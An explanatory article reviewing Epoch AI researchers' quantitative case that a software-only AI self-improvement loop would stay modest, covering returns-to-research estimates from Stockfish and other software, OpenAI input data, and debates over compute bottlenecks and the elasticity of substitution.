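# Epoch AI researchers' case that software-only AI self-improvement will stay modest

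## What a software-only feedback loop is, and what would make it modest

AI systems get better for two broad reasons: developers train them with more computing power and find software that makes better use of the computing power they already have. AI systems now do a growing share of the research into better software. If they came to do all of it, a feedback loop could form without any new chips. Better software would let the existing chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers would find even better software.

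Some forecasters expect such a loop to lead to a software intelligence explosion (or "software-only singularity"), in which progress accelerates sharply on a fixed stock of chips. Others expect the loop to speed up progress a little, or to run fast briefly and then stall. Much of the quantitative case for these milder outcomes comes from current and former staff of the research organisation Epoch AI.

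### Epoch AI and the authors

Epoch AI is a nonprofit, founded in 2022, that gathers data on AI models, chips and benchmarks and studies where the technology is heading. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, writes in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it is funded by philanthropy and by paid work for clients, including OpenAI, and that its staff have varied opinions about AI. Many of the arguments about the feedback loop appeared in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, where posts give their authors' views, not the organisation's. Some pieces have guest authors or co-authors from outside Epoch.

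Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu (a co-founder of Epoch) and Anson Ho (a researcher there) wrote the 2024 paper that most of the early numbers come from. Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that a shortage of compute would probably stop the loop early. Ho has since written about what drives software progress. David Owen, a senior researcher, examined how well AI agents do AI research, most recently in an October 2026 piece with Lynette Bye for Epoch AI's newsletter. Phil Trammell, Epoch's Head of Economics, added the argument about limits on parallel work in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

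Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 to found Mechanize with Barnett, who had already left by the time of the launch. *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025) describes a start-up that builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents can learn ordinary jobs. The founders' company therefore depends on automating ordinary work, which they had argued matters more than automating research. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, though people often bet on views they already hold.

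### Compute, software and effective compute

In a 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho defines software progress as needing less training compute to reach the same level of capability. Examples include better training data and the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer behind today's language models. Ho also compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same amount of training compute. The later model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

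Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software. If a developer uses four times as much compute, and its software needs a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold. Ho's best guess is that software alone has been multiplying effective compute by about 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he calls the evidence behind such figures "pretty shoddy".

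These figures concern training efficiency. A loop that works by multiplying AI researchers depends instead on how much compute it takes to *run* each one. Ho notes that the two kinds of efficiency are separate. They probably move together to some extent, but an estimate of one is only a proxy for the other.

Suppose a fixed stock of chips runs 1,000 AI researchers, and after six months their discoveries have halved the compute each one needs. The same chips can now run 2,000 researchers, but the easy discoveries are gone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, each of which was a large gain that nobody can make again. If the next halving needs less than twice the work of the last one, it will take less than six months and the loop will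 speed up, but if it needs more than twice the work, the loop will slow down even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

### The law of motion and the threshold at r = 1

Economists have a standard equation for this race between more researchers and harder problems. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to study economic growth, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software:

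growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is the research effort going into it, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger β is, the more each past improvement slows the next. λ measures how much progress speeds up when more effort is applied at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. Below 1, doubling them less than doubles the pace, because they partly duplicate one another's work.

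In ordinary industries E comes from outside the equation, because better crop yields do not breed more agronomists. Automated AI research is different. If A measures how much research a unit of compute can perform, and c is the fixed stock of compute, then E = cA. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if β is larger. This condition is usually written as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research, and the threshold is r = 1. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The post that accompanied the paper, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, uses the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" above the threshold and "fizzle" below it.

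When λ = 1 and r = 0.8, β is 1.25, so the growth rate varies as A^(−0.25) and falls by about 16 percent with each doubling of A. With λ still at 1 and r = 1.25, β is 0.8, so the growth rate varies as A^0.2 and rises by about 15 percent with each doubling. The table shows both cases over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to research (r) | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Time for the first two doublings | Time for ten doublings |
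|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls about 16% | 13 months | about 12 years |
| 1 | unchanged | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | rises about 15% | 11 months | just under 3 years |

At r = 1.25 the doublings come so fast that the equation reaches infinite efficiency in a little under four years. Nobody takes the infinity literally, because physical limits would intervene first. The third column shows that after a year of the loop, the path that explodes and the path that fizzles are only about two months apart, which makes the question hard to settle by watching.

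The simple version makes the strong assumption that better software acts like more researchers, never smarter ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggests calling what this version describes a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence. The simple version also makes the strong assumption that every research task is already automated. Tadepalli drops that assumption and finds that two returns must both exceed 1. One tracks how fast software raises the research output of each chip on the tasks AI can do. The other tracks how fast the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks and constrains the rest less. The lower of the two returns sets the long-run pace.

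For Epoch's researchers, the most important assumption in the simple model is that research effort is the only input to progress. The 2024 post already warned that the model overstates the case for a singularity if progress also depends on experiments and software does little to reduce the compute they need.

### When research needs compute as well as researchers

To bring experiments in, the same literature replaces E with a combination of two inputs: research labour L, which AI can multiply, and experimental compute K, which stays fixed. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

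F(K, L) = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

α is the weight on compute. The number people argue about is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. In practical terms, if researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-conscious lab will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent. Some authors quote ρ instead. A σ of 0.7, for instance, corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

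When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for missing experiments by designing better ones or learning more from small ones. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. Extra researchers help at first, but eventually they are waiting for the same chips, and research output approaches a ceiling. When σ is exactly 1, adding labour always raises output and there is no ceiling, but each doubling raises it by the same limited proportion.

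In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale worked out what each case implies for the loop, given here in the symbols used above. With σ above 1, the loop still explodes if r exceeds 1. At σ = 1, (1 − α) · r must exceed 1, because only the labour share of research grows. If compute's share is one half, r must therefore exceed 2. With σ below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which would mean that ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

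In this model, σ is decisive in the very long run but less so over shorter periods. The LessWrong post *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the production function is static: it describes how one month's researchers and chips combine to produce that month's research. Feedback from one month to the next comes from the law of motion, which has to contain the production function. A loop with σ slightly below 1 can therefore accelerate for a long time before the ceiling matters. What K should count is also disputed. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the scarce input is experiments, not chips, and that better software lets the same chips run more experiments.

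### What "modest" can mean

People who call the likely outcome modest may have quite different futures in mind.

One possibility is that the loop produces no self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining if, with outside inputs held fixed, technology grows faster when its level is higher. An r below 1 rules this out but still allows a great deal of progress. Suppose automation multiplies research effort by ten on the day it arrives, with λ = 1 and r = 0.8. Growth starts at ten times its old rate and then declines, but by the equation it does not return to the old rate until efficiency has risen ten-thousandfold. An r below 1 therefore makes for a modest outcome only if the initial jump in effort is also modest, or if something else, such as scarce compute, limits progress.

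Progress could also speed up modestly, perhaps to twice its old pace, and stay there. Trammell describes such a case, in which the tools for coordinating many researchers improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may then raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

The speed-up could also be large but end soon. This is closest to what Erdil and Barnett had in mind when they wrote that a singularity might "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement", meaning before software became ten times as efficient. At Ho's best guess for recent progress, a factor of ten is about a year's worth of software gains; at 3 times a year, a rate that several published estimates support, it is about two years' worth. Making that much progress in a few weeks would be startling, but AI would still end up roughly where it was already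 heading. This is why Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, distinguish how fast progress becomes from how much of it happens before the feedback loop ends.

The threshold for an explosion also varies. Davidson sets it at a gain of five orders of magnitude (100,000-fold) in effective training compute in under a year, with no new hardware. A thousandfold gain in a year would not count by that standard. Ho uses nearly the same threshold to explain why he leans against an explosion. He thinks AI progress "would definitely speed up" but doubts that software would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year, an outcome he gives about a 15 percent chance.

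## Estimates of the returns to software research

Nobody has fully automated AI research, so r can't yet be measured for it. The nearest substitute is to study a field where people have been improving software for years and, if records of research effort and efficiency gains exist, find the r that fits them best. Erdil and colleagues did this for a chess engine and four other kinds of software, in a paper that was mostly a survey of statistical methods. Both sides have since used its estimates as a starting point for their arguments.

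### Dividing one growth rate by another

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both have grown exponentially for a long time, the law of motion requires that β times the growth rate of efficiency equal λ times the growth rate of effort, so r = λ/β is the ratio of the two growth rates. If a field's efficiency grows 10 percent a year while its effort grows 20 percent a year, its r is 0.5.

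This shortcut can be very inaccurate in a young field. If a new project's team never grows, its software still improves, because by the end of the second year the team has done twice as much total work as by the end of the first. But the growth rate of effort is zero, so the ratio is infinite. The ratio is reliable only after effort has grown steadily for long enough that cumulative effort grows about as fast as yearly effort.

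### The chess engine Stockfish

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine, and one of the strongest. Its developers keep unusually complete public records, from which Erdil and colleagues obtained 255 usable measurements of its progress, starting in 2013.

Elo points measure chess strength, but the law of motion is stated in terms of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues converted one to the other using the Stockfish project's figures on how many Elo points the engine gains when it runs faster. In their conversion, a gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by exp(ΔE/142.987), so 99 points equal a doubling of computing power. A new version that is 200 points stronger plays as well as the old version would with about four times the computing power.

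They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of computers the project uses to try out developers' proposed changes.

Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish adopted NNUE, a small neural network, to judge positions. An ordinary statistical fit assigns almost no probability to such a jump, so accommodating it distorts the rest of the fit. The three researchers therefore included in the law of motion a kind of random noise that allows occasional large upward jumps. They then found the values of λ and β that made the record most probable.

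The best fit had λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. Doubling the number of tests raised the pace of progress by about 31 percent, and each doubling of efficiency lowered it by about 28 percent. Dividing λ by β gives an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. That is a little below the threshold of 1, but if the error follows a bell curve, there is about a one-in-eight chance that r is above 1.

Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year while its tests grew 23 percent a year, a ratio of 2.4. Using this ratio as a shortcut would have given a very different answer, that the returns to chess-engine research were far above the threshold.

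The better estimate is also open to some doubt, because effort may respond to progress as well as cause it. A project that is going well attracts volunteers and developers. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding a variable that affects progress only through its effect on effort, but Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable one.

Each test also uses computer time, so the number of tests is closer to a measure of experiments than of researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could increase the number of proposed changes much more easily than the number of tests. If so, 0.83 is probably too high an estimate of what extra research labour alone would achieve.

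### Four fields with one growth rate each

For the other four kinds of software, the only record of progress was an average growth rate over several years. These were computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources under constraints). Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the different people who published papers on each subject.

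One growth rate cannot determine λ, β and the other unknowns in the equation, so the researchers used Bayesian inference. They began with very loose assumptions about λ and β, which together implied that r was as likely to be above 1 as below it, with a 90 percent interval from 0.027 to 37.5. They then gave more weight to combinations of values that made the observed growth likely.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Ratio of growth rates | Median r | 90 percent interval for r |
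|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, and using a single growth rate per field narrowed the range a great deal. But the medians are still fairly close to the simple ratios, especially for vision and reinforcement learning. For Stockfish, the only software with enough data to check, the simple ratio was almost three times too high. If the ratios for these four fields were too high by the same factor, only SAT solvers would still be above 1. There is no particular reason to think the same factor applies to them, but one growth rate per field is too little data to check.

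The SAT result is the only one whose whole interval lies above 1, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in the abstract of a 2020 paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in SAT solving. This is a reasonable way to get a rough figure, but I would not want a forecast of explosive growth to depend on it.

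The separate estimates of λ also look strange. Their medians run from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Earlier studies of research in general tend to find that it less than doubles the pace. The hope is that errors in λ and β mostly cancel when one is divided by the other.

As Epoch AI pointed out in its post on the results, the vision figure is about the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure is about how much practice a system needs. The loop depends on the compute needed to run AI researchers, so for those two fields an r of 1 is not the exact boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

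### The American economy, and why chess got the most weight

Estimated returns to research are higher for software than for the US economy as a whole. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the economy-wide returns were about 0.32. They measured output by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Productivity grew 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew 5.15 percent a year. Erdil and colleagues fitted their own model to the same data and got about 0.25, which means that doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by only 19 percent.

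The comparison suggests that software research has unusually high returns, but the American figure is weakly supported. Productivity and research effort rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so the data contain little information about what would have happened if effort had changed differently. For separating λ from β, the 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. The fit also could not rule out that research effort, measured this way, had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13).

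Stockfish passed that test. Erdil and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that effort had no effect (p = 0.004). When they fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data and used it to predict the rest, the version that included effort also did slightly better than the version without it. They chose the 80 percent cut-off so that the first part would include the 2020 jump.

The researchers trusted the Stockfish estimate most, mainly because it drew on hundreds of observations, which let them check whether the model fitted at all. The other software had one observation each. But chess engines are a narrow subject, and whether their r carries over to language models is a matter of judgement. In Epoch AI's post, the researchers called the chess result weak evidence against an explosion, "if AI R&D is anything like" the work of improving chess engines. They also thought it very plausible,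 from all five cases, that the returns to software research exceed 1.

They were cautious about an explosion because software progress may depend on better hardware. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar speeds, and one explanation is that better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. Every estimate of r in the study comes from a period when computers were getting faster. AI improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips would not have that help.

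### Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models

None of the 2024 estimates was for language models. In a 2025 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns for these models in two ways.

They first repeated the Bayesian method for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using counts of papers. The central estimates were again above 1, with the highest for language models. The intervals were again wide, and together they included values above and below 1.

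But papers are a poor measure of what goes into a modern language model. Much of the work consists of training models and never appears in a journal. So Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring the inputs directly, using OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of staff since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This is the growth-rate ratio again, with the two inputs combined into a weighted average:

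r = g_A / [ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L]

Here g_A is the growth rate of software efficiency, g_K of compute and g_L of staff. The weight ε is the elasticity of research output with respect to compute, so if compute rises by 1 percent and staff stays the same, research output rises by ε percent.

They put in the following values, where the growth rates are natural logarithms per year:

- Compute grew at 1.3, which means it multiplied by about 3.7 each year.
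- Staff grew at 0.85, or about 2.3 times a year.
- Software efficiency grew at 1.1, or about 3 times a year.
- The compute elasticity was 0.67.

Ho and Whitfill estimated the elasticity from OpenAI's 2024 budget. In a competitive market, a lab that spends sensibly divides its money so that each input's share of spending matches its elasticity. The budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute's share 59 percent. Counting only research staff, adding their equity and using a broader definition of research spending raised the share to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill used the average of the two shares.

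The weighted growth of inputs is 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

That figure applies when compute and labour both grow. With compute fixed and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, the number to compare with 1 is r × (1 − ε), or 0.96 × 0.33, which is about 0.32. This is well below 1, so the loop slows down. Ho and Whitfill noted that the same correction also brings their estimates from paper counts below 1.

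A σ below 1 would make fixed compute an even tighter limit. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI labs' records.

The same method gave too high an estimate for Stockfish, but it should be more accurate here because OpenAI's inputs roughly tripled every year. When inputs grow that fast, most of the effort ever spent is recent, so total effort soon grows at about the same rate as yearly effort. The remaining uncertainty is in the four inputs to the estimate, of which software progress is the hardest to estimate.

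### The objection that software progress is faster than 3× a year

Daniel Eth and Davidson, who have written together about the feedback loop, objected that 3 times a year was too low. The figure came from a 2024 study, whose lead author was Ho, that covered only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large mass of text. It left out post-training, the later stage that has produced much of the recent improvement in reasoning. If the same researchers and chips yielded more progress than Ho and Whitfill assumed, the returns must be higher.

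Ho largely accepted this in Epoch AI's 2026 post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where he settled on a best guess of about 10 times a year. He wrote that the change should raise estimates of r "several-fold". In the formula above, going from 3 to 10 times a year only about doubles r, because r depends on the natural logarithm of the yearly rate, which rises from 1.1 to 2.3. The table repeats the calculation for Ho's best guess and for both ends of his 80 percent interval.

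| Software progress per year | Natural log | r | r × 0.33, for fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 3× | 1.1 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10× | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 50× | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

If software improves 10-fold a year, r is well above the threshold of 1 before the correction for fixed compute and well below it afterwards. For the corrected r to reach 1, software would have to improve about 33-fold a year, which is towards the top of Ho's interval.

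So the objection succeeds against the claim that r itself is below 1, but it does not by itself overturn the conclusion that a loop on fixed chips would slow down. That conclusion now depends on the compute correction, and therefore on the 0.67 used for compute's share. The corrected figure at 10 times a year is about 0.85 if compute's share is 59 percent, the low end of Ho and Whitfill's range, and about 0.48 if it is 75 percent.

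Other reasonable-looking inputs can push the estimate above 1. A reply in *All of deep's Comments + Replies*, a page of exchanges on the Alignment Forum, does the same calculation with compute growing 4x a year, labour growing 1.6x a year and a compute share of 0.4. It takes software progress of 3.5x a year, squares it, and gets 1.8 after correcting for fixed compute. Without the squaring, the same inputs give 0.9.

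The squaring rests on a belief that useful AI labour grows faster than training efficiency. When training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train a smarter model with the same chips, and that model may be more than twice as useful for research as the old one. The commenter had previously assumed that labour and efficiency grew at the same rate. Ho and Whitfill assumed this too. Their version of the loop holds for training efficiency only if research ability rises in proportion to effective training compute.

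Whether to square matters as much as whether software progress is 3 or 10 times a year. With squaring, and Ho and Whitfill's other inputs unchanged, progress of only about 6 times a year is enough to reach the threshold. At 10 times a year, the figure is 1.3 with squaring and 0.66 without it. I know of no measurement that settles which is closer, and Ho and Whitfill said there is little data on how greater intelligence translates into research output.

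### What the authors doubted

Ho and Whitfill spent much of their post explaining why their own estimates might mislead.

Fields and companies use ideas developed elsewhere. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a great deal to work on computer vision. A count of language-model papers leaves out that work, and a count of OpenAI's chips and staff leaves out the academic research OpenAI draws on.

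They suspected that leaving out academic staff and compute makes r look too low. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of inputs without changing the growth of software. But they also said that ideas from outside the large labs may be worth much less, since nobody knows whether those ideas will work at the scale of the largest models.

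The data on outputs are limited in another way. Language models have only an average rate of software progress, with no detailed record like Stockfish's. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress had been steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up. This also complicates Eth and Davidson's objection. Ho was unsure how fast software had been improving before the recent growth of post-training. If tenfold a year is a recent rate, comparing it with average input growth since 2022 will overstate r.

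Neither version of the estimate includes data as a separate input, yet AI companies now spend billions of dollars on it, and Ho thinks better data may account for most software progress. If those gains are credited to researchers and experimental compute alone, the estimate could be too high or too low, depending on whether spending on data grew faster or slower than spending on the other inputs. He also thinks existing estimates drastically overstate r because some apparent software progress came from larger training runs, which could not keep growing on a fixed stock of chips.

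Another problem is the equation itself, which Jones wrote for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. A software intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years, and there are no data from anywhere near that range. Taken literally, the equation implies that progress could become almost instantaneous if enough researchers were added at once. Ho and Whitfill objected that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models, could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because the copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come after others.

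The equation also omits the researchers' intelligence, even though unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would contribute almost nothing to AI research. Accounting for intelligence could raise r a great deal if smarter researchers are much more productive. It could also lower r if what matters is the growth of intelligence itself, which may have been much slower than the growth of effective compute.

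These doubts do not all suggest errors in the same direction, so no correction is obvious. They make it hard to put much trust in the difference between 0.8 and 1.2, which determines the outcome in the simple loop.

### The experiments they proposed

Ho and Whitfill concluded that more statistics on the same records would add little, and that researchers should run experiments.

One proposal was to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Existing studies infer this from models that differ in many ways at once. Researchers could instead train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, and see how much each change contributes. If data accounted for most of the gains, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion somewhat less likely. They added that a self-improvement loop would still be possible in that case, because AI systems might improve data too, by filtering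 it, checking it or building practice environments.

They also suggested giving researchers compute budgets at random and measuring how much each discovers. Random assignment would remove a bias in all records from real labs, where the most promising people and projects tend to get the most chips. If researchers with small budgets made nearly as many useful discoveries as those with large ones, the 0.67 would look too high, and the correction for fixed compute would shrink.

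Finally, they proposed testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can make progress with experiments that use little compute. But testing this at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

Researchers have since made some progress on questions of scale. Ho's 2026 post discusses experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who trained older and newer kinds of language model at a range of sizes and compared their efficiency. The runs were small, so applying the results to recent models meant extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers took their figure for data improvements from earlier literature and did not cover post-training.

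In 2026, Ho was still asking for larger versions of these experiments and for a test of what happens to software progress when researchers run short of compute. Such a test would give direct evidence about the number that most affects the calculations above.

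## The argument that fixed compute caps the speed-up

Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute assumes σ is 1, which puts no ceiling on the speed of research. In a 2025 piece for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett made the stronger claim that researchers and experiments are probably complements, with σ below 1, so that a fixed stock of chips caps the speed of research.

### Why research needs experiments

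Erdil and Barnett conceded that if researchers' effort were the only input to software progress, a singularity would be about as likely as not. But they thought it very unlikely that effort alone could improve software by many orders of magnitude. Research also needs data from experiments. For example, nobody knows whether a promising idea for a new training method works until a lab trains a model with it, and that takes chips.

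If these inputs are complements, a lab with plenty of AI researchers eventually needs someone to manufacture more chips. Erdil and Barnett agreed that AI could speed up manufacturing too, but only after companies had deployed it throughout the chip supply chain and probably well beyond it, by which point the loop would no longer be software-only.

How soon chips become the limit depends on σ. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of its value for AI research, so they looked for indirect evidence.

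They noted that AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress of the various kinds of software, each at about 3 to 4 times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as they said, it does not show whether researchers could replace experiments. A field that attracts a lot of money will buy many chips and hire many researchers, and it will probably progress quickly whatever σ is. The two rates may also differ, since Ho's later best guess for Epoch AI put progress at 10 times a year, well above the growth of compute.

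The value of σ comes from the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett used this as an example of how common complementarity is in the rest of the economy. The estimate is a reasonable starting point when nobody has measured σ for AI research, but a factory's machines and a lab's chips do quite different jobs.

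Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that people have long automated parts of research with software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, AI coding tools, yet scientific progress had not surged. They took this as evidence that the tasks within research are complements, so that when one speeds up, the others still limit progress. They acknowledged that this offers little direct evidence about thought and experiments. The evidence also dates from early 2025, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites newer surveys and benchmarks suggesting that AI systems are increasingly useful for finding better algorithms.

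Erdil and Barnett called the evidence low-quality and did not rule out a σ of 1 or more. They concluded only that people should treat a software-only singularity as unlikely by default.

Other models reach different results depending on whether they include experimental compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats it as the research input that drives better algorithms, which rules out a software-only singularity by assumption. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out and gets an explosion in 49 percent of simulations.

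### The maximum speed

The ceiling follows from the production function F(K, L) given earlier. Set K and L to 1 today, so that research output is also 1, and then let L grow without limit while K stays at 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears. What remains is

maximum research output = α^(1/ρ)

At σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. If compute and labour have equal weight (α = 0.5), even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make software progress at most about 5 times as fast as it is today. Davidson worked out this version of the argument in his reply for Forethought, where he rounded ρ to −0.4 and got a maximum of about 6.

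The maximum speed-up also depends on the weight given to compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67, the maximum at σ = 0.7 is only about 2.5 times. The table shows how quickly research approaches each maximum.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.7, α = 0.67 | σ = 0.7, α = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), α = 0.5 | σ = 1, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.7× | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 2.2× | 3.7× | 6× | 10× |
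| 1,000× | 2.4× | 4.5× | 10× | 32× |
| 100,000× | 2.5× | 5× | 20× | 316× |
| Unlimited | 2.5× | 5× | 32× | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.7, a hundredfold increase in labour already achieves most of the possible speed-up. Raising σ to 0.83 makes the maximum speed-up more than six times as large.

These figures assume that the pace of progress rises in proportion to research output (λ = 1). If it rises more slowly, the ceiling is lower. At λ = 0.5, for example, the ceiling of 5 becomes about 2.2.

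### How far the loop gets before it fizzles

Erdil and Barnett said that, at a σ of 0.7, the loop would fizzle before software became ten times as efficient, not that progress would top out at five times its present speed. Davidson wrote that he was not sure where the tenfold figure came from, and offered the ceiling on speed as his reconstruction. But capping the speed of progress does not limit the total gain in efficiency.

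Their figure makes more sense as an estimate of when *acceleration* ends. When σ is below 1, the test for σ = 1, that (1 − α) · r must exceed 1, still applies at each moment, but labour's share of research falls as researchers become plentiful.

Suppose σ is 0.7, α is 0.5 and the number of AI researchers grows in step with efficiency. Labour's share starts at 0.5, so r must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. By the time software is ten times as efficient, labour's share is about 0.27, and r must exceed 3.7. The highest median estimate of r in Erdil and colleagues' 2024 study was 3.5, for SAT solvers. So if σ is 0.7, the acceleration would very probably end before software became ten times as efficient, as Erdil and Barnett said. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the more general point that a loop that accelerates now may not keep accelerating, because bottlenecks can weaken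 the feedback.

After that, progress continues but slows down. Imagine that a lab gets unlimited AI researchers overnight, that its software had been improving 3-fold a year, and that r is 1.25. With a ceiling of 5, the law of motion gives the following gains in efficiency:

| Time since automation | Unlimited researchers, fixed compute | Old trend of 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8× | 3× |
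| 2 years | 17× | 9× |
| 3 years | 28× | 27× |

The lab is almost a year ahead of the old trend after the first year and level with it by the end of the third. This comparison shows how modest the outcome would be if Erdil and Barnett were right about σ. It does not mean that automation would be useless, because the old trend depended on a growing supply of chips and staff. In practice the lab would go on buying chips and make more progress than either column shows.

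### Davidson's case for a higher σ

Davidson agreed that a σ of 0.7 would rule out an explosion, but he doubted that anyone should apply a number from manufacturing to AI research.

Even within economics, 0.7 is one estimate of σ among many. Davidson had heard of values of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings from about 2 to about 100 when α is 0.5. σ is hard to estimate because many other things change at the same time as labour and capital. This makes σ less certain, but isn't in itself a reason to expect it to be higher.

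The differences between a factory and an AI lab provide such a reason. A very clever team at a washing-machine factory could improve the production line a bit, but an AI researcher can optimise every part of the software, test an idea on a much smaller model, or stop an experiment early once it is clearly failing. Factories have little that corresponds to answering the same question with a smaller experiment.

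Davidson also argued that bottlenecks weaken over time. Most economic estimates measure how output responds within a year or so, but over decades, economies behave more as if σ were 1. To explain this, Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that when workers suddenly become plentiful, they get in each other's way at first, but firms later find production methods that make better use of them. Davidson thought that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. But finding ways to do good AI research with few experiments may itself require experiments.

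His most direct argument was that the ceilings are implausibly low. He asked how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today. After talking to AI researchers about what so much labour could do, he found a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, and had some doubts about anything below 30 times. If α is 0.5, these judgements imply that ρ is above −0.3 and probably above −0.2. If α is 0.67, the thresholds rise to about −0.17 and −0.12, so a higher weight on compute makes his intuition harder to reconcile with the usual estimates.

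An offhand guess from inside a lab gives this argument some support and suggests that compute is very important. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher working on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who thought that ten times as much compute might make the programme five times faster. At σ = 1, this implies a weight on compute of 0.7, close to Ho and Whitfill's figure. At σ = 0.7, it implies a weight of 0.79 and caps the speed-up at 1.7 times. It is hard to believe that unlimited, perfect researchers could not double the pace of the Gemini programme. Either the guess overstates what more compute would do, or σ is above 0.7.

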